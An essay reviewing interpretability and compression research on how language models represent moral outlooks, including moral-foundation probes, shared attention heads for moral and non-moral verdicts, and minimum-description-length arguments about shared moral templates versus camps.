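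A model may know the axes along which people differ without knowing how widely people spread along them. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used language models to simulate 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. They told each model a person's age, sex and position on a numerical left–right scale, then had it choose between the same pairs of policy proposals the person had seen. They fitted a two-dimensional map to the choices. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4–10.5% of the variance of the real people's. In Chile, when they left out the left–right number, a classifier could no longer tell simulated left-wing people from simulated right-wing people.

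One detail fits the map view surprisingly well. With only a bare number to go on, the simulated Chilean left and right from one model, Qwen3-32B, tended to divide over the proposals in the opposite direction from the real left and right, with a correlation of −0.44. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labeled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to 0.41. The model seems to have had a usable axis and to have needed words to tell it which end was which. (In France and Brazil, the correlation was positive even without labels.)

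These models were post-trained and had three facts about each person, while a base model reading someone's essay has far more information. The low variance is therefore weak evidence against a map in base models, but it does show that a model can reproduce recognizable political divisions and still represent the population very poorly.

### Roles and characters

Authors differ in many ways besides politics. The Assistant Axis study by Lu and colleagues covers a much wider range of characters. In that study, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among 275 roles. The first component is very similar in all three models and runs from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as bard and ghost, to businesslike ones, such as reviewer and consultant. Between the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, the top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

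*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the directions for several personas through a base model's training and found that they changed most early on and then settled. So a base model seems to represent many characters using a fairly small set of shared axes, much as the map view predicts.

However, roles aren't moral outlooks, and characters as different as a ghost and a consultant might agree about theft. In Qwen 3 32B, the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the model's normal Assistant character, although the demon gave harmful answers more often. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, which are closer to ethics than roles are. The first component for traits ran from ones such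 as calm and conscientious to ones such as impulsive and bitter, which is mostly a difference in temperament.

The study also can't show what the characters have in common, because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average, which removed any verdict that all the characters share. Defenders of the map view can cite the study as evidence that a few axes describe how characters differ, but not as evidence that the axes are all there is.

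### Shared values with different priorities

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognize the same basic values but prioritize them differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) lists the ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, is opposite power. Self-direction is opposite conformity because it is hard to put both independence and obedience first.

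The circle can do the same work as the line in an ideal-point model. In an idealized version, a person's rating of value k is

m + A · cos(θₖ − φ),

where θₖ is the value's angle on the circle, φ is the angle of the person's strongest priority, A measures how strong the person's preferences are, and m is the person's average rating. The ten angles are the same for everyone, so three numbers per person predict ten ratings. Two people whose φ differ by 180° have exactly opposite priorities, and the same circle describes them both. Real people fit this pattern only loosely.

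In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers instructed language models to answer Schwartz's questionnaire as simulated people with different value priorities. In every model tested, the correlations between the values reproduced Schwartz's circular pattern. This may be partly because the models were trained on text about his theory, which is famous.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each value by subtracting a model's average activations on answers that did not express the value from its average activations on answers that did. They did this once for ordinary answers and once for answers written under an instruction to prioritize the value, then extracted the direction common to both. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two principal components of the ten resulting directions accounted for 72.5% of the variation, compared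 with the 22% or so that ten unrelated directions would give. The layout resembled Schwartz's circle, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 when the values were grouped into his four broader categories. Adding a value's direction to the activations made the model express that value more, even in languages the researchers had not used to find the direction.

These results favor a map that is specifically about values, but correlations, like principal components, leave out agreement. If everyone on Earth ranked benevolence first, the circle would look no different. (Cross-cultural surveys do in fact find broadly similar average rankings.)

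### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie described something similar in the meanings of moral and political words. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he argued that people will always dispute the proper use of words such as "democracy", "art" and "social justice", and that these disputes can be reasonable. Such a word expresses approval of a complex achievement whose parts people can weigh differently. For democracy, the parts he lists include citizens' power to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and active participation in public life.

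Two authors might disagree about whether a country with fair elections and very low turnout is a democracy or a sham. A model could predict both authors by storing the parts of the concept of democracy once and estimating how much weight each author gives to each part. It would not need to store whether the country is really a democracy. This goes further than the political axes because it applies to the words people use to state their moral views as well as to the views themselves.

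But Gallie's account also requires agreement. The parties must recognize the authority of some original exemplar, such as a shared democratic tradition, and they must know that others contest their use of the word. Without a common exemplar, they might be using one word for two concepts, and there would be no real dispute to map.

### How much agreement a map requires

Critics of the map view can generalize this point and reply that people must agree on a great deal before anyone can plot their differences on common axes. Donald Davidson argued similarly in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can make sense of disagreement only against a background of shared belief. The writers in the earlier abortion example fit this description, since they share most of the principles behind their dispute.

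Maps of voting omit this background by design. The proof in *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting*, which shows how to recover legislators' order from their votes, uses only non-unanimous votes, because a unanimous vote provides no information about that order. If a legislature agreed on 900 bills and split on 100, its map would come entirely from the 100.

Much of the background isn't moral, as a defender of the map view can point out. Agreeing on what an abortion is, or on which arguments the other side will make, doesn't commit anyone to a verdict. But some of the background is moral. If nearly every author treats suffering as a reason against an act, they share a moral principle, even if they disagree about how much weight to give it. In Gallie's example, too, both authors count participation in a democracy's favor.

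The ideal-point model itself has room for such agreement. One common way to write it gives the probability that person i approves of act j as

σ(aⱼxᵢ + bⱼ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, xᵢ is the person's position, aⱼ is how strongly the act divides people along the axis, and bⱼ is how much approval it gets from someone at position zero. For torturing a stranger for fun, aⱼ would be close to zero and bⱼ would be a large negative number, so the model would predict condemnation from everyone. That bⱼ is an entry in a template of common verdicts. For a divisive act, aⱼ is large and the person's position does most of the work. A network that learned something like this formula would store a common ethic and a map of disagreement together.

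The dispute is then about how much each part contributes, which varies with the people and the questions. In Congress, one axis sorts most votes. With Chilean data, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used each real person's first 18 choices to predict the last two. Always guessing the proposal that was more popular overall was right 67.9% of the time, while the two-dimensional map, which also used each person's own position, was right 66.2% of the time. Eighteen choices may be too few to place someone accurately, and a popular policy isn't the same as a moral verdict. Still, for these ordinary adults, adding each person's position did not improve on predictions from overall popularity. Legislators belong to parties that bundle their opinions, and most authors in a training corpus are not legislators.

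## The case that the shared core is general evaluation, not morality

The formula σ(aⱼxᵢ + bⱼ) is not specific to morality. Suppose j stands for a pizza topping instead of an act. Then bⱼ is how much someone at position zero likes the topping, aⱼ is how strongly the topping divides people, and xᵢ is a person's position on a scale from cautious to adventurous eaters. Cheese has a high bⱼ and pineapple a large aⱼ. A network that learned the formula from arguments about abortion could also use it to predict arguments about pizza.

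On the third view, something like this happens throughout the network. Moral judgment is only part of the evaluation in a training corpus, which also contains product reviews, match reports and complaints about landlords, and predicting all of these requires much the same computation. Something favorable probably follows "The soup was cold and the waiter sighed at us, but", and an excuse or a kindness probably follows "He lied to her for years, but". In both cases the network has to track whether the evaluation is positive or negative and how "but" is likely to change it. Sarcasm and faint praise also work much the same way in restaurant reviews and sermons.

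If compression makes a network share its moral machinery across authors, that is a reason to expect it to share machinery across subjects too, because both save space. A separate moral evaluator would be worth storing only if moral judgments followed patterns that other judgments don't, and even then the network would only need to store the difference. A model could then predict a million moral outlooks without containing a moral model. It would store what various authors tend to think of lying or eating meat, and turn that into words of praise or blame with the same machinery it uses to predict opinions about how soup tastes. In work on emergent misalignment, training on unpopular aesthetic tastes moved a model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, which suggests this kind of sharing.

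### The same dispute about people

Psychologists disagree about whether human moral judgment is a separate capacity. Elliot Turiel argued from the 1970s onward that moral rules and social conventions belong to separate domains of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his test. An experimenter tells a child about someone who hits a classmate or chews gum in class, then asks whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school. By their fourth birthday, most children distinguish the two cases, typically answering that hitting would still be wrong but chewing gum would be fine if the rules were different.

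Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, first published in 2006, proposed a single system for norms instead. One mechanism learns whatever rules the surrounding community enforces by punishment. Another stores these rules and motivates people to follow them and to punish violators. Rules about violence, food and burial can all go into the same store. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, compared this theory with Turiel's and favored the single system. Their evidence includes a 1993 study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, in which poorer Brazilians and Americans judged it seriously wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag in private, regardless of what any authority said. Many held this view even when they agreed that nobody was harmed, although Turiel's theory predicts that pattern of answers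 only for harm, injustice and violated rights.

Sripada and Stich's system still excludes rules that people follow only out of prudence, which Kelly and Stich assign to other parts of the mind. The third view's general evaluator is broader than anything in either theory, because it would handle theft, rudeness, carelessness and cold soup alike.

### Moral foundations as directions

Two of the main studies of language models use Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. According to the theory, people's moral judgments draw on several distinct and partly innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which was added later. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. People who put more weight on the binding concerns tend to be more conservative. In a rival account,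 Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm.

If a network has machinery specific to morality, its representations of these foundations should share something that its representations of other concepts lack. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for this in three small base models from the OLMo family. For each of the six foundations, the study used 40 pairs of sentences, with one sentence about the foundation and the other neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The probe gives a weight to each number in the activation, and together the weights form a direction from neutral text toward text about, say, loyalty.

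If the cosine similarities between the six directions were close to 1, the network would only be detecting that a text concerns morality. Similarities close to 0 would mean that it represents the foundations as six unrelated topics. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), and their average similarity was 0.013.

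A simple model helps to interpret the figure of 0.26. Write each direction as

vᵢ = √c · u + √(1 − c) · wᵢ,

where u is an axis common to all six foundations and the wᵢ are private parts, at right angles to u and to one another. The cosine similarity between any two of the directions is then exactly c. With c = 0.26, about a quarter of each direction (measured by squared length) is common, and about three quarters belong to one foundation. When Reblitz-Richardson instead computed the directions by subtracting average activations, the mean similarity was about 0.41. So the size of the common part depends on the method, but with either method the private part is larger, which is hard to describe as a small variation on a shared core.

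The common part forms early in training. The mean similarity was 0.06 in the untrained network, rose to 0.18 after 1,000 training steps and 0.34 after 5,000, and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The probes were already about 97% accurate by step 5,000. The network seems to learn what the foundations have in common first and then separate them somewhat, as one would expect if it stored the overlap once and added details later.

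The nature of the overlap is less clear. Contrasting any vivid text with bland text can create a common axis. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the six non-moral concepts with a single shared pool of 40 neutral sentences, their average similarity jumped to 0.53. Giving each moral sentence its own neutral partner should remove most of this effect, but sentences about cruelty and betrayal are still more upsetting than their partners. Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether the common axis reflects emotional charge instead of morality, and names this as the study's main gap. Sentiment was the only emotional concept among the six non-moral ones, so its low similarity to tense and grammatical number doesn't show whether six emotional topics would share an axis.

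I would expect the comparison to favor morality in another way as well.

Care, fairness and loyalty are related concepts, whereas nobody would expect tense, topic and sentiment to have much in common. A harder test would compare the six foundations with six kinds of non-moral evaluation, such as judging cooking to be bad, prose clumsy or driving reckless.

Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 short scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The two versions of each foundation's direction were only weakly similar (0.07 to 0.21). Directions for different foundations, computed from Reblitz-Richardson's own sentences, were more alike (about 0.41 with the same method). Having only five scenarios per foundation would lower the similarity between versions, but each direction probably also reflects the particular sentences used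 to compute it.

### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the network builds moral dilemmas out of the foundations. There were 300 short scenarios, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of foundations, a new probe learned to tell the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. The measure of interest is

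S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane of its two foundations‖²,

which is 1 if the two foundations fully account for the dilemma direction and 0 if they contribute nothing.

On average, the plane of a dilemma's two foundations explained only 11.8% of the dilemma direction, even at the layer where each pair scored highest. That is clearly more than the 4.4% for planes of two unrelated foundations, but the dilemma direction is still about 70° from the plane. Using all six foundations explained little more. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, such as the tension between two duties. Some of it is probably style, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, because the dilemmas are short stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements.

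The two foundations contributed almost equally to the explained part, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents the conflict without resolving it. But the probes were trained only to recognize that a text contains a dilemma, not whether the nurse was right, so their directions couldn't be expected to show which side wins.

### Agreement with human readers, and steering

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and used a comparison closer to Turiel's question. They took about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and about 200 in which someone merely breaks a social convention. To find a direction for loyalty, for example, they subtracted a model's average activation on the convention scenarios from its average on the loyalty scenarios. They did this in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion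 parameters, half of them base models.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human readers had labeled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labeled posts lay further along the matching direction than the comparison posts at the layer where the separation was greatest. So some of these distinctions are present in the models before post-training. But the separation is modest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most successful base model, a labeled post outranked a comparison post about 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, labeled posts tended to rank below comparison posts in a third of the layers, compared with 4% after post-training.

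Yu and colleagues checked whether their directions could just reflect unpleasant language. On a standard word-based sentiment score, the loyalty scenarios averaged +0.21, the authority scenarios −0.19 and the conventional ones +0.01, so the moral scenarios were not uniformly more negative. This partly provides the control that Reblitz-Richardson's study lacks. But a score based on charged words can miss a calmly described betrayal, and intensity of feeling is different from positive or negative tone.

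Yu and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that the directions do more than label topics. They added multiples of each direction to the activations while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's endorsement of the foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the multiple added. They chose the layer for each model by how well it responded, which makes a high count more likely. Steering also changed answers about political ideology, with the binding foundations shifting them toward conservatism, as they do in people. These results fit the map view rather well, since the same directions that distinguish moral topics can shift a model between outlooks. But steering toward the topic of authority could simply raise a model's agreement with any statement about authority, which may explain part of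 the effect.

Yu and colleagues argue that the separate directions support the pluralism of Moral Foundations Theory over the view that morality is all about harm. That conclusion seems premature, because a network with a single scale of harm would still need to distinguish a desecrated grave from a rigged election, and that difference in topic would also appear as separate directions.

The two studies also disagree about how the foundations are arranged. In Yu and colleagues' models, sanctity stands apart from the other foundations in 12 of 14 cases, while loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14. In Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, care and sanctity form the most stable pair. Neither study recovers the theory's division into individual and binding concerns, though Reblitz-Richardson's significance test had too few foundations to detect it. The studies used different sentences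 and measures, which may explain the disagreement. But if human text contained one moral structure that every network had to learn, we might expect the results to be more consistent.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

A direct test of the third view has to compare moral verdicts with other verdicts. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Its principal component analysis of a model's activations during judgments of value statements found an axis that strongly predicted the model's choices. Pushing the activations along that axis also shifted the model's sentiment ratings of news headlines, which is not a moral task. An axis for giving favorable answers of any kind could have the same effect, and such an axis is close to the third view.

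*Value Entanglement* (2026) tests whether models confuse one kind of good with another, and reports that some do. One of its tests starts with 17 sentences about acts that range from very immoral to very moral, and adds increasing numbers of grammatical errors to make four versions of each. The errors don't change how moral the act is, so a model that separates morality from grammar should give all four versions about the same moral rating.

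Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, traced verdicts back to individual attention heads. They point out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, with one version better than the other:

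| Standard | Situation | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | A child is crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | A first camping trip is coming up | Inspecting the tent | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | A guest arrives at a party | Greeting the host | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetics | Hedges grow outside a historic mansion | Trimming them | Hacking them |
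| Evidence | A writer is about to cite a surprising statistic | Verifying it | Trusting it |

Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the other four standards, and 40 concerned the quality of a thing, such as a harvest, rather than anyone's conduct.

Liga and colleagues tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models. They gave each model the phrases followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The score for each phrase was the total probability the model gave to 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total for 14 negative ones. The difference between the scores for the better and worse versions of a phrase measures how much more positively the model rates the better one.

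They then ran each model on the worse version while replacing the output of one attention head with its output on the better version. If the verdict improves, that head helps to carry the preference. Writing eₕ for the change that head h causes, its share of the effect is

|eₕ| / Σ |eₖ|,

where the sum runs over all heads in the model. Shares matter because nearly every head has a larger raw effect on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, a test that ignored this would have classed 442 of the 512 heads as moral.

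For each model, an earlier search on different phrases had picked out the ten heads that seemed most involved in moral judgment. On the new pairs, these heads contributed as much to other normative verdicts, such as the one on hacking at a hedge, as to moral verdicts, such as the one on mocking a child. Averaged over the 14 models, their share on moral pairs divided by their share on the other normative pairs was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

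Removing the ten heads' contribution weakened both kinds of verdict by similar amounts, whatever the wording of the prompt:

| Text after or around the phrase | Moral preference lost | Other normative preference lost |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally", after two example sentences | 23% | 28% |
| "is", after two example sentences | 18% | 21% |
| "is", with nothing else | 24% | 22% |
| "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
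| A question asking whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% |

Removing ten random heads usually caused a loss of a few percent at most. Liga and colleagues also used 400 sentences written by other people, from the ETHICS benchmark. Half described acceptable acts, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten selected heads reduced the models' difference between the two groups by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads.

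The mechanism also applies to things other than conduct. Liga and colleagues added phrases about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. When the prompt didn't contain "morally", the ten heads had the same share for these as for breaches of etiquette or prudence. The team also computed a direction from the better and worse versions of non-moral norms and added it to the activations. This made all 14 models evaluate everything more favorably, including moral acts and harvests. The pattern of effects across heads was similar in base and post-trained versions of the same model, so learning to predict text was probably enough to produce it.

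Their study also shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for a moral feature. They decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The features that best separated moral prompts from neutral ones responded mainly to the word "morally". These features were nearly as active for a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" as for a real moral question, and almost inactive for a moral question without the word.

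The result has limits. The ten heads account for only part of each preference, although choosing new heads on the new moral pairs did not reveal a specifically moral set either. When Liga and colleagues had the models choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of supplying an evaluative word, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and bigger ones might be organized differently because they have more room to store things separately.

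### Detecting moral content and judging it

Reblitz-Richardson found an axis common to the moral foundations, while Liga and colleagues found no heads that specialize in moral verdicts. These findings are compatible because recognizing that a text concerns morality is a different task from deciding whether an act is right. Reblitz-Richardson's probes learned to recognize moral content. A sentence about comforting a child and a sentence about mocking one both concern care, so a probe for care should respond to both, even though we would judge the two acts differently.

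After a few examples, every model Liga and colleagues tested could complete "is a matter of" with a suitable word, such as "morality" or "manners", and the models' answers matched the annotators' on 81 to 92% of the phrases. The models also distinguished not fastening a child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral matter, from not fastening one's own, which is mainly prudential. So the models store which standard applies, but they use largely the same attention heads to reach verdicts under different standards.

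Knowing that a matter is moral does affect the verdict slightly. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues found the direction associated with moral words and removed it, or swapped it for the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight, this reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%, and had less effect or none on the other pairs. As a rough summary, one could write

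verdict ≈ (1 + ε · m) · v,

where v is the output of the general evaluator, m is 1 for moral matters and 0 for others, and ε is somewhere around 0.02 to 0.12. On this picture the moral label slightly strengthens a verdict that the network would have reached anyway.

Reblitz-Richardson's common axis may be emotional charge, though this is untested. If the axis responds to upsetting text of every kind, even the detection of moral content may rely partly on something more general, which would bring the studies even closer together. But the seatbelt example suggests that models also have a real moral category, since the danger and nearly all the words are the same in both versions.

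Defenders of a common ethic can reasonably reply that a verdict requires standards as well as machinery for applying them. Before any attention head can pass along the information that mocking a child is bad, the network must have learned that it is bad, and it may have stored this separately from its standards for hedges and tents. Similarly, a court can use the same procedure for murder and parking offenses while applying different laws to each. Liga and colleagues found that the ten heads draw on the words that differ between the two versions and act mostly through later parts of the network, but they say they can't yet tell what the heads compute, so the standards could lie elsewhere.

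The study is good evidence that moral and other verdicts share a pathway, but it doesn't show that a model lacks a common ethic. Moral standards may well take far more bits to describe than the pathway, because the list of what people condemn and excuse is long and full of exceptions. The third view is right about the core only if most authors share little besides the pathway, and the wide agreement about torture and murder makes that doubtful.

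### Verdicts without authors

None of the three main studies compares different authors. One AI model generated Reblitz-Richardson's sentences from handwritten examples. Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts by many people, but grouped them by moral foundation rather than by author. Liga and colleagues kept only pairs for which at least four of five annotators agreed on the better version, which excludes most of the questions that divide people. These studies show what a network shares across topics and standards, but not whether it uses the same parts to predict what a vegan and a hunter would write.

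Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could give a model several paragraphs by a vegan, end with "Eating a steak is", and find the attention heads that carry the verdict, then do the same with paragraphs by a hunter. If the same heads carried opposite verdicts, that would be evidence that the model uses shared components across outlooks. Finding where the two runs start to differ would help show what the network stores separately for each author.

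The three views differ on three questions. Does compression force a network to have a shared core at all, or can storing outlooks separately take less space? If there is a core, how much of a particular author's outlook does it predict? And when authors disagree, does the core favor one side?

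## When the shortest description of many outlooks has a shared core

Suppose that authors answer 1,000 yes/no moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died. A template contains one answer to each question, and each author matches it with probability 0.9, independently on every question. The template's answers can't be predicted from the questions, so a coder who hasn't seen any author's answers has to treat yes and no as equally likely. How many authors must there be before storing the template saves space?

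### One template

Encoding each author's answers separately takes 1,000 bits per author, one for each answer, because without the template even a very typical author's answers look like coin flips.

The alternative is a two-part code. As Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, define it, the sender first transmits a hypothesis and then the data encoded with its help. Here the hypothesis is the template, which takes 1,000 bits, and the sender then records only where each author departs from it. The average cost per question is

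H(0.9) = 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits,

or about 469 bits for an author's 1,000 answers.

| Authors | Total bits, each author coded separately | Total bits with the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,469 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,938 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,690 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 469 million |

The template saves space from the second author on. If authors follow it only 60% of the time, each one costs about 971 bits, so the template saves just 29 bits per author. It still pays for its own 1,000 bits from about the 35th author. In general, a template that authors follow with probability p saves space once their number exceeds

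1 / (1 − H(p)).

For p = 0.51 that is about 3,500 authors, and for p = 0.501 about 350,000. With millions of authors, even a very slight common tendency is enough for the shortest code to contain a shared core.

For the same reason, we can infer little about the size of a shared core from its existence. At 60% agreement, an author's departures from the template take 971 of the original 1,000 bits, so it would be odd to call such an outlook a small variation on the template. Step 4 of the argument from compression is that a well-trained model holds a shared core, with each outlook a small variation on it. The arithmetic supports the claim that there is a shared core, but it doesn't show that the variations are small.

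The coder could also share information between authors without a template, by writing out the first author's answers in full and recording how each later author differs from them. Two authors give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each later author takes about 680 bits. Two authors take 1,680 bits in total, which is less than the template method needs. The template method is shorter from the fourth author on, with 2,876 bits against 3,040. The shorter description therefore treats one author as the standard when there are only a few, but when there are many it stores a list of answers that probably no author gives in full.

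### Two camps

The authors could instead be split into two equally large camps. The camps' templates agree on 700 questions and give opposite answers to the other 300, which might include questions about abortion or eating meat. Each author follows their own camp's template 90% of the time.

Suppose the coder has one template and no record of the camps. The 700 agreed questions take 0.469 bits each, or 328 bits per author. On the 300 contested questions, half the authors mostly match the template and half mostly contradict it, so the template doesn't help predict the answers and each one takes a full bit. The total is about 628 bits per author. This estimate favors the single template because it assumes the coder has a list of which 300 questions to treat as unpredictable. Without that list, the coder would have only the overall match rate of 78% and would need about 760 bits per author.

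The coder can do better by adding a list of the 300 questions on which the camps reverse. The base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 300 questions from 1,000 is about 880, so the list takes about 880 bits, stored once. Each author then needs 470 bits, one to identify the camp and 469 for departures from that camp's template. The list therefore saves space once there are six authors, measured against the generous figure of 628 bits each, or four authors, measured against 760.

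Compression therefore stores the disagreement as readily as the agreement. Once the list is in place, an author in a divided population costs only one bit more than an author in a population with a single template. (Either camp's template can serve as the base, and the length is the same.)

A general result about tables supports this. *Compressing Tabular Data via Latent Variable Estimation* (2023) considers tables in which each row and each column has a hidden type, and the entry in a cell depends on both types. For a table with m rows and n columns, the best possible number of bits per cell is at most

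H(X|U,V) + H(U)/n + H(V)/m,

where X is the entry, U the row's type and V the column's type. Let the rows be authors and the columns questions. An author's type is the camp, which takes 1 bit. A question's type is the base template's answer, which takes 1 bit, together with whether the camps reverse it, which takes about 0.88. The formula then gives 0.469 + 1/1,000 + 1.88/m bits per answer. For a million authors, the last term almost disappears, and the table compresses nearly as well as if someone had supplied the types for free. Standard compression methods don't reach this rate in general, but a method that first estimates the hidden types does.

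The coder could instead store each camp's template in full, which takes 2,000 bits rather than the 1,880 for one template and a list of reversals. Each author takes another 470 bits either way, so sharing a template saves only about 120 bits in total, however many authors there are. If the camps disagreed on 500 questions, it would save about 5 bits, because a list of 500 reversals is nearly as long as a second template.

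Having many authors therefore guarantees sharing within a camp, but gives much less reason to expect sharing between camps. Describing a million authors in two camps takes 470 million bits, so a network would save almost nothing by avoiding the extra 120 bits needed to store two separate moralities. The example probably understates the benefit of sharing in real text, because real verdicts depend on concepts such as consent or promising, which both camps use and which take far more than one bit to describe. But the camps would then share concepts much more than verdicts, and shared concepts are the part of the natural abstractions argument that John Wentworth was confident about.

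### Whether the core is unique

A preference for short codes gives little reason to expect one code over another of nearly the same length. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) calls compression "promiscuous" because someone can compress the same data by grasping very different structures. Two networks might compress the same authors' outlooks equally well and still have different cores.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set out conditions under which this can't happen. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

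- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Temperature satisfies redundancy because either of two chunks of the gas, some distance apart, is enough to measure it. It satisfies mediation because, once someone knows the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk carry no further information about those in the other.

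The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. If a latent can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, its information must be common to both, and a mediator has to contain everything they have in common. So if Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can compute the other's. If only Alice's latent is natural, Bob's still determines hers, provided that his satisfies mediation.

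Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever connects it to X₂. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so X₁ must determine it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Both theorems allow small errors in the conditions.

### Authors as observables

In the questionnaire, each author's 1,000 answers are one observable and the template is the latent. With a single template, mediation holds exactly because, given the template, one author's departures from it carry no information about another's.

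Redundancy is harder to satisfy. The theorem requires strong redundancy, meaning that each observable must determine the latent by itself. A single author's answers leave about 469 of the template's 1,000 bits uncertain, because a reader can't tell which answers are departures. The forum post *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* contrasts strong redundancy with weak redundancy, which requires only that the remaining observables determine the latent when any one is left out. A thermometer in any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium gives the water's temperature, so the temperature is strongly redundant. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die reveal its bias fairly well, but a single roll doesn't, so the bias is only weakly redundant, as is the template.

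The post's usual remedy is to group observables, for example by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. The same remedy works for authors. If each observable is a group of 25 authors who follow the template 90% of the time, a majority vote within either group recovers all 1,000 answers with a probability above 99.9%. If they follow it only 60% of the time, a group of about 500 authors comes close to that probability.

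Strong redundancy can fail even for large groups when authors fall into moral camps. Suppose one group contains only authors from the first camp and the other only authors from the second. We can recover each camp's template from its own group, but not which 300 questions the other camp reverses, so about 880 bits remain uncertain. Real authors often describe their opponents' views to attack them, which would remove some of this uncertainty. If both groups contain plenty of authors from each camp, we can recover both templates from either group, and strong redundancy holds. Weak redundancy holds even for individual authors, as long as each camp has many members.

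With mixed groups, the natural latent consists of both camps' templates. The 700 agreed answers alone don't qualify, because they fail mediation. Even if you know those answers, seeing how one group splits on the contested questions still helps you predict how the other group splits. So in this example the theorem singles out one core, which contains both the agreement and the disagreement.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with camps more directly, because it allows different latent variables for different subsets of the observables. *A Summary of Condensation* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A good description has one variable for the location of each group, one for the location of each cluster, and one for the shape that all four clusters share. For moral outlooks, there might be a variable for each tradition, one for each faction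 within a tradition, and one for whatever all authors have in common.

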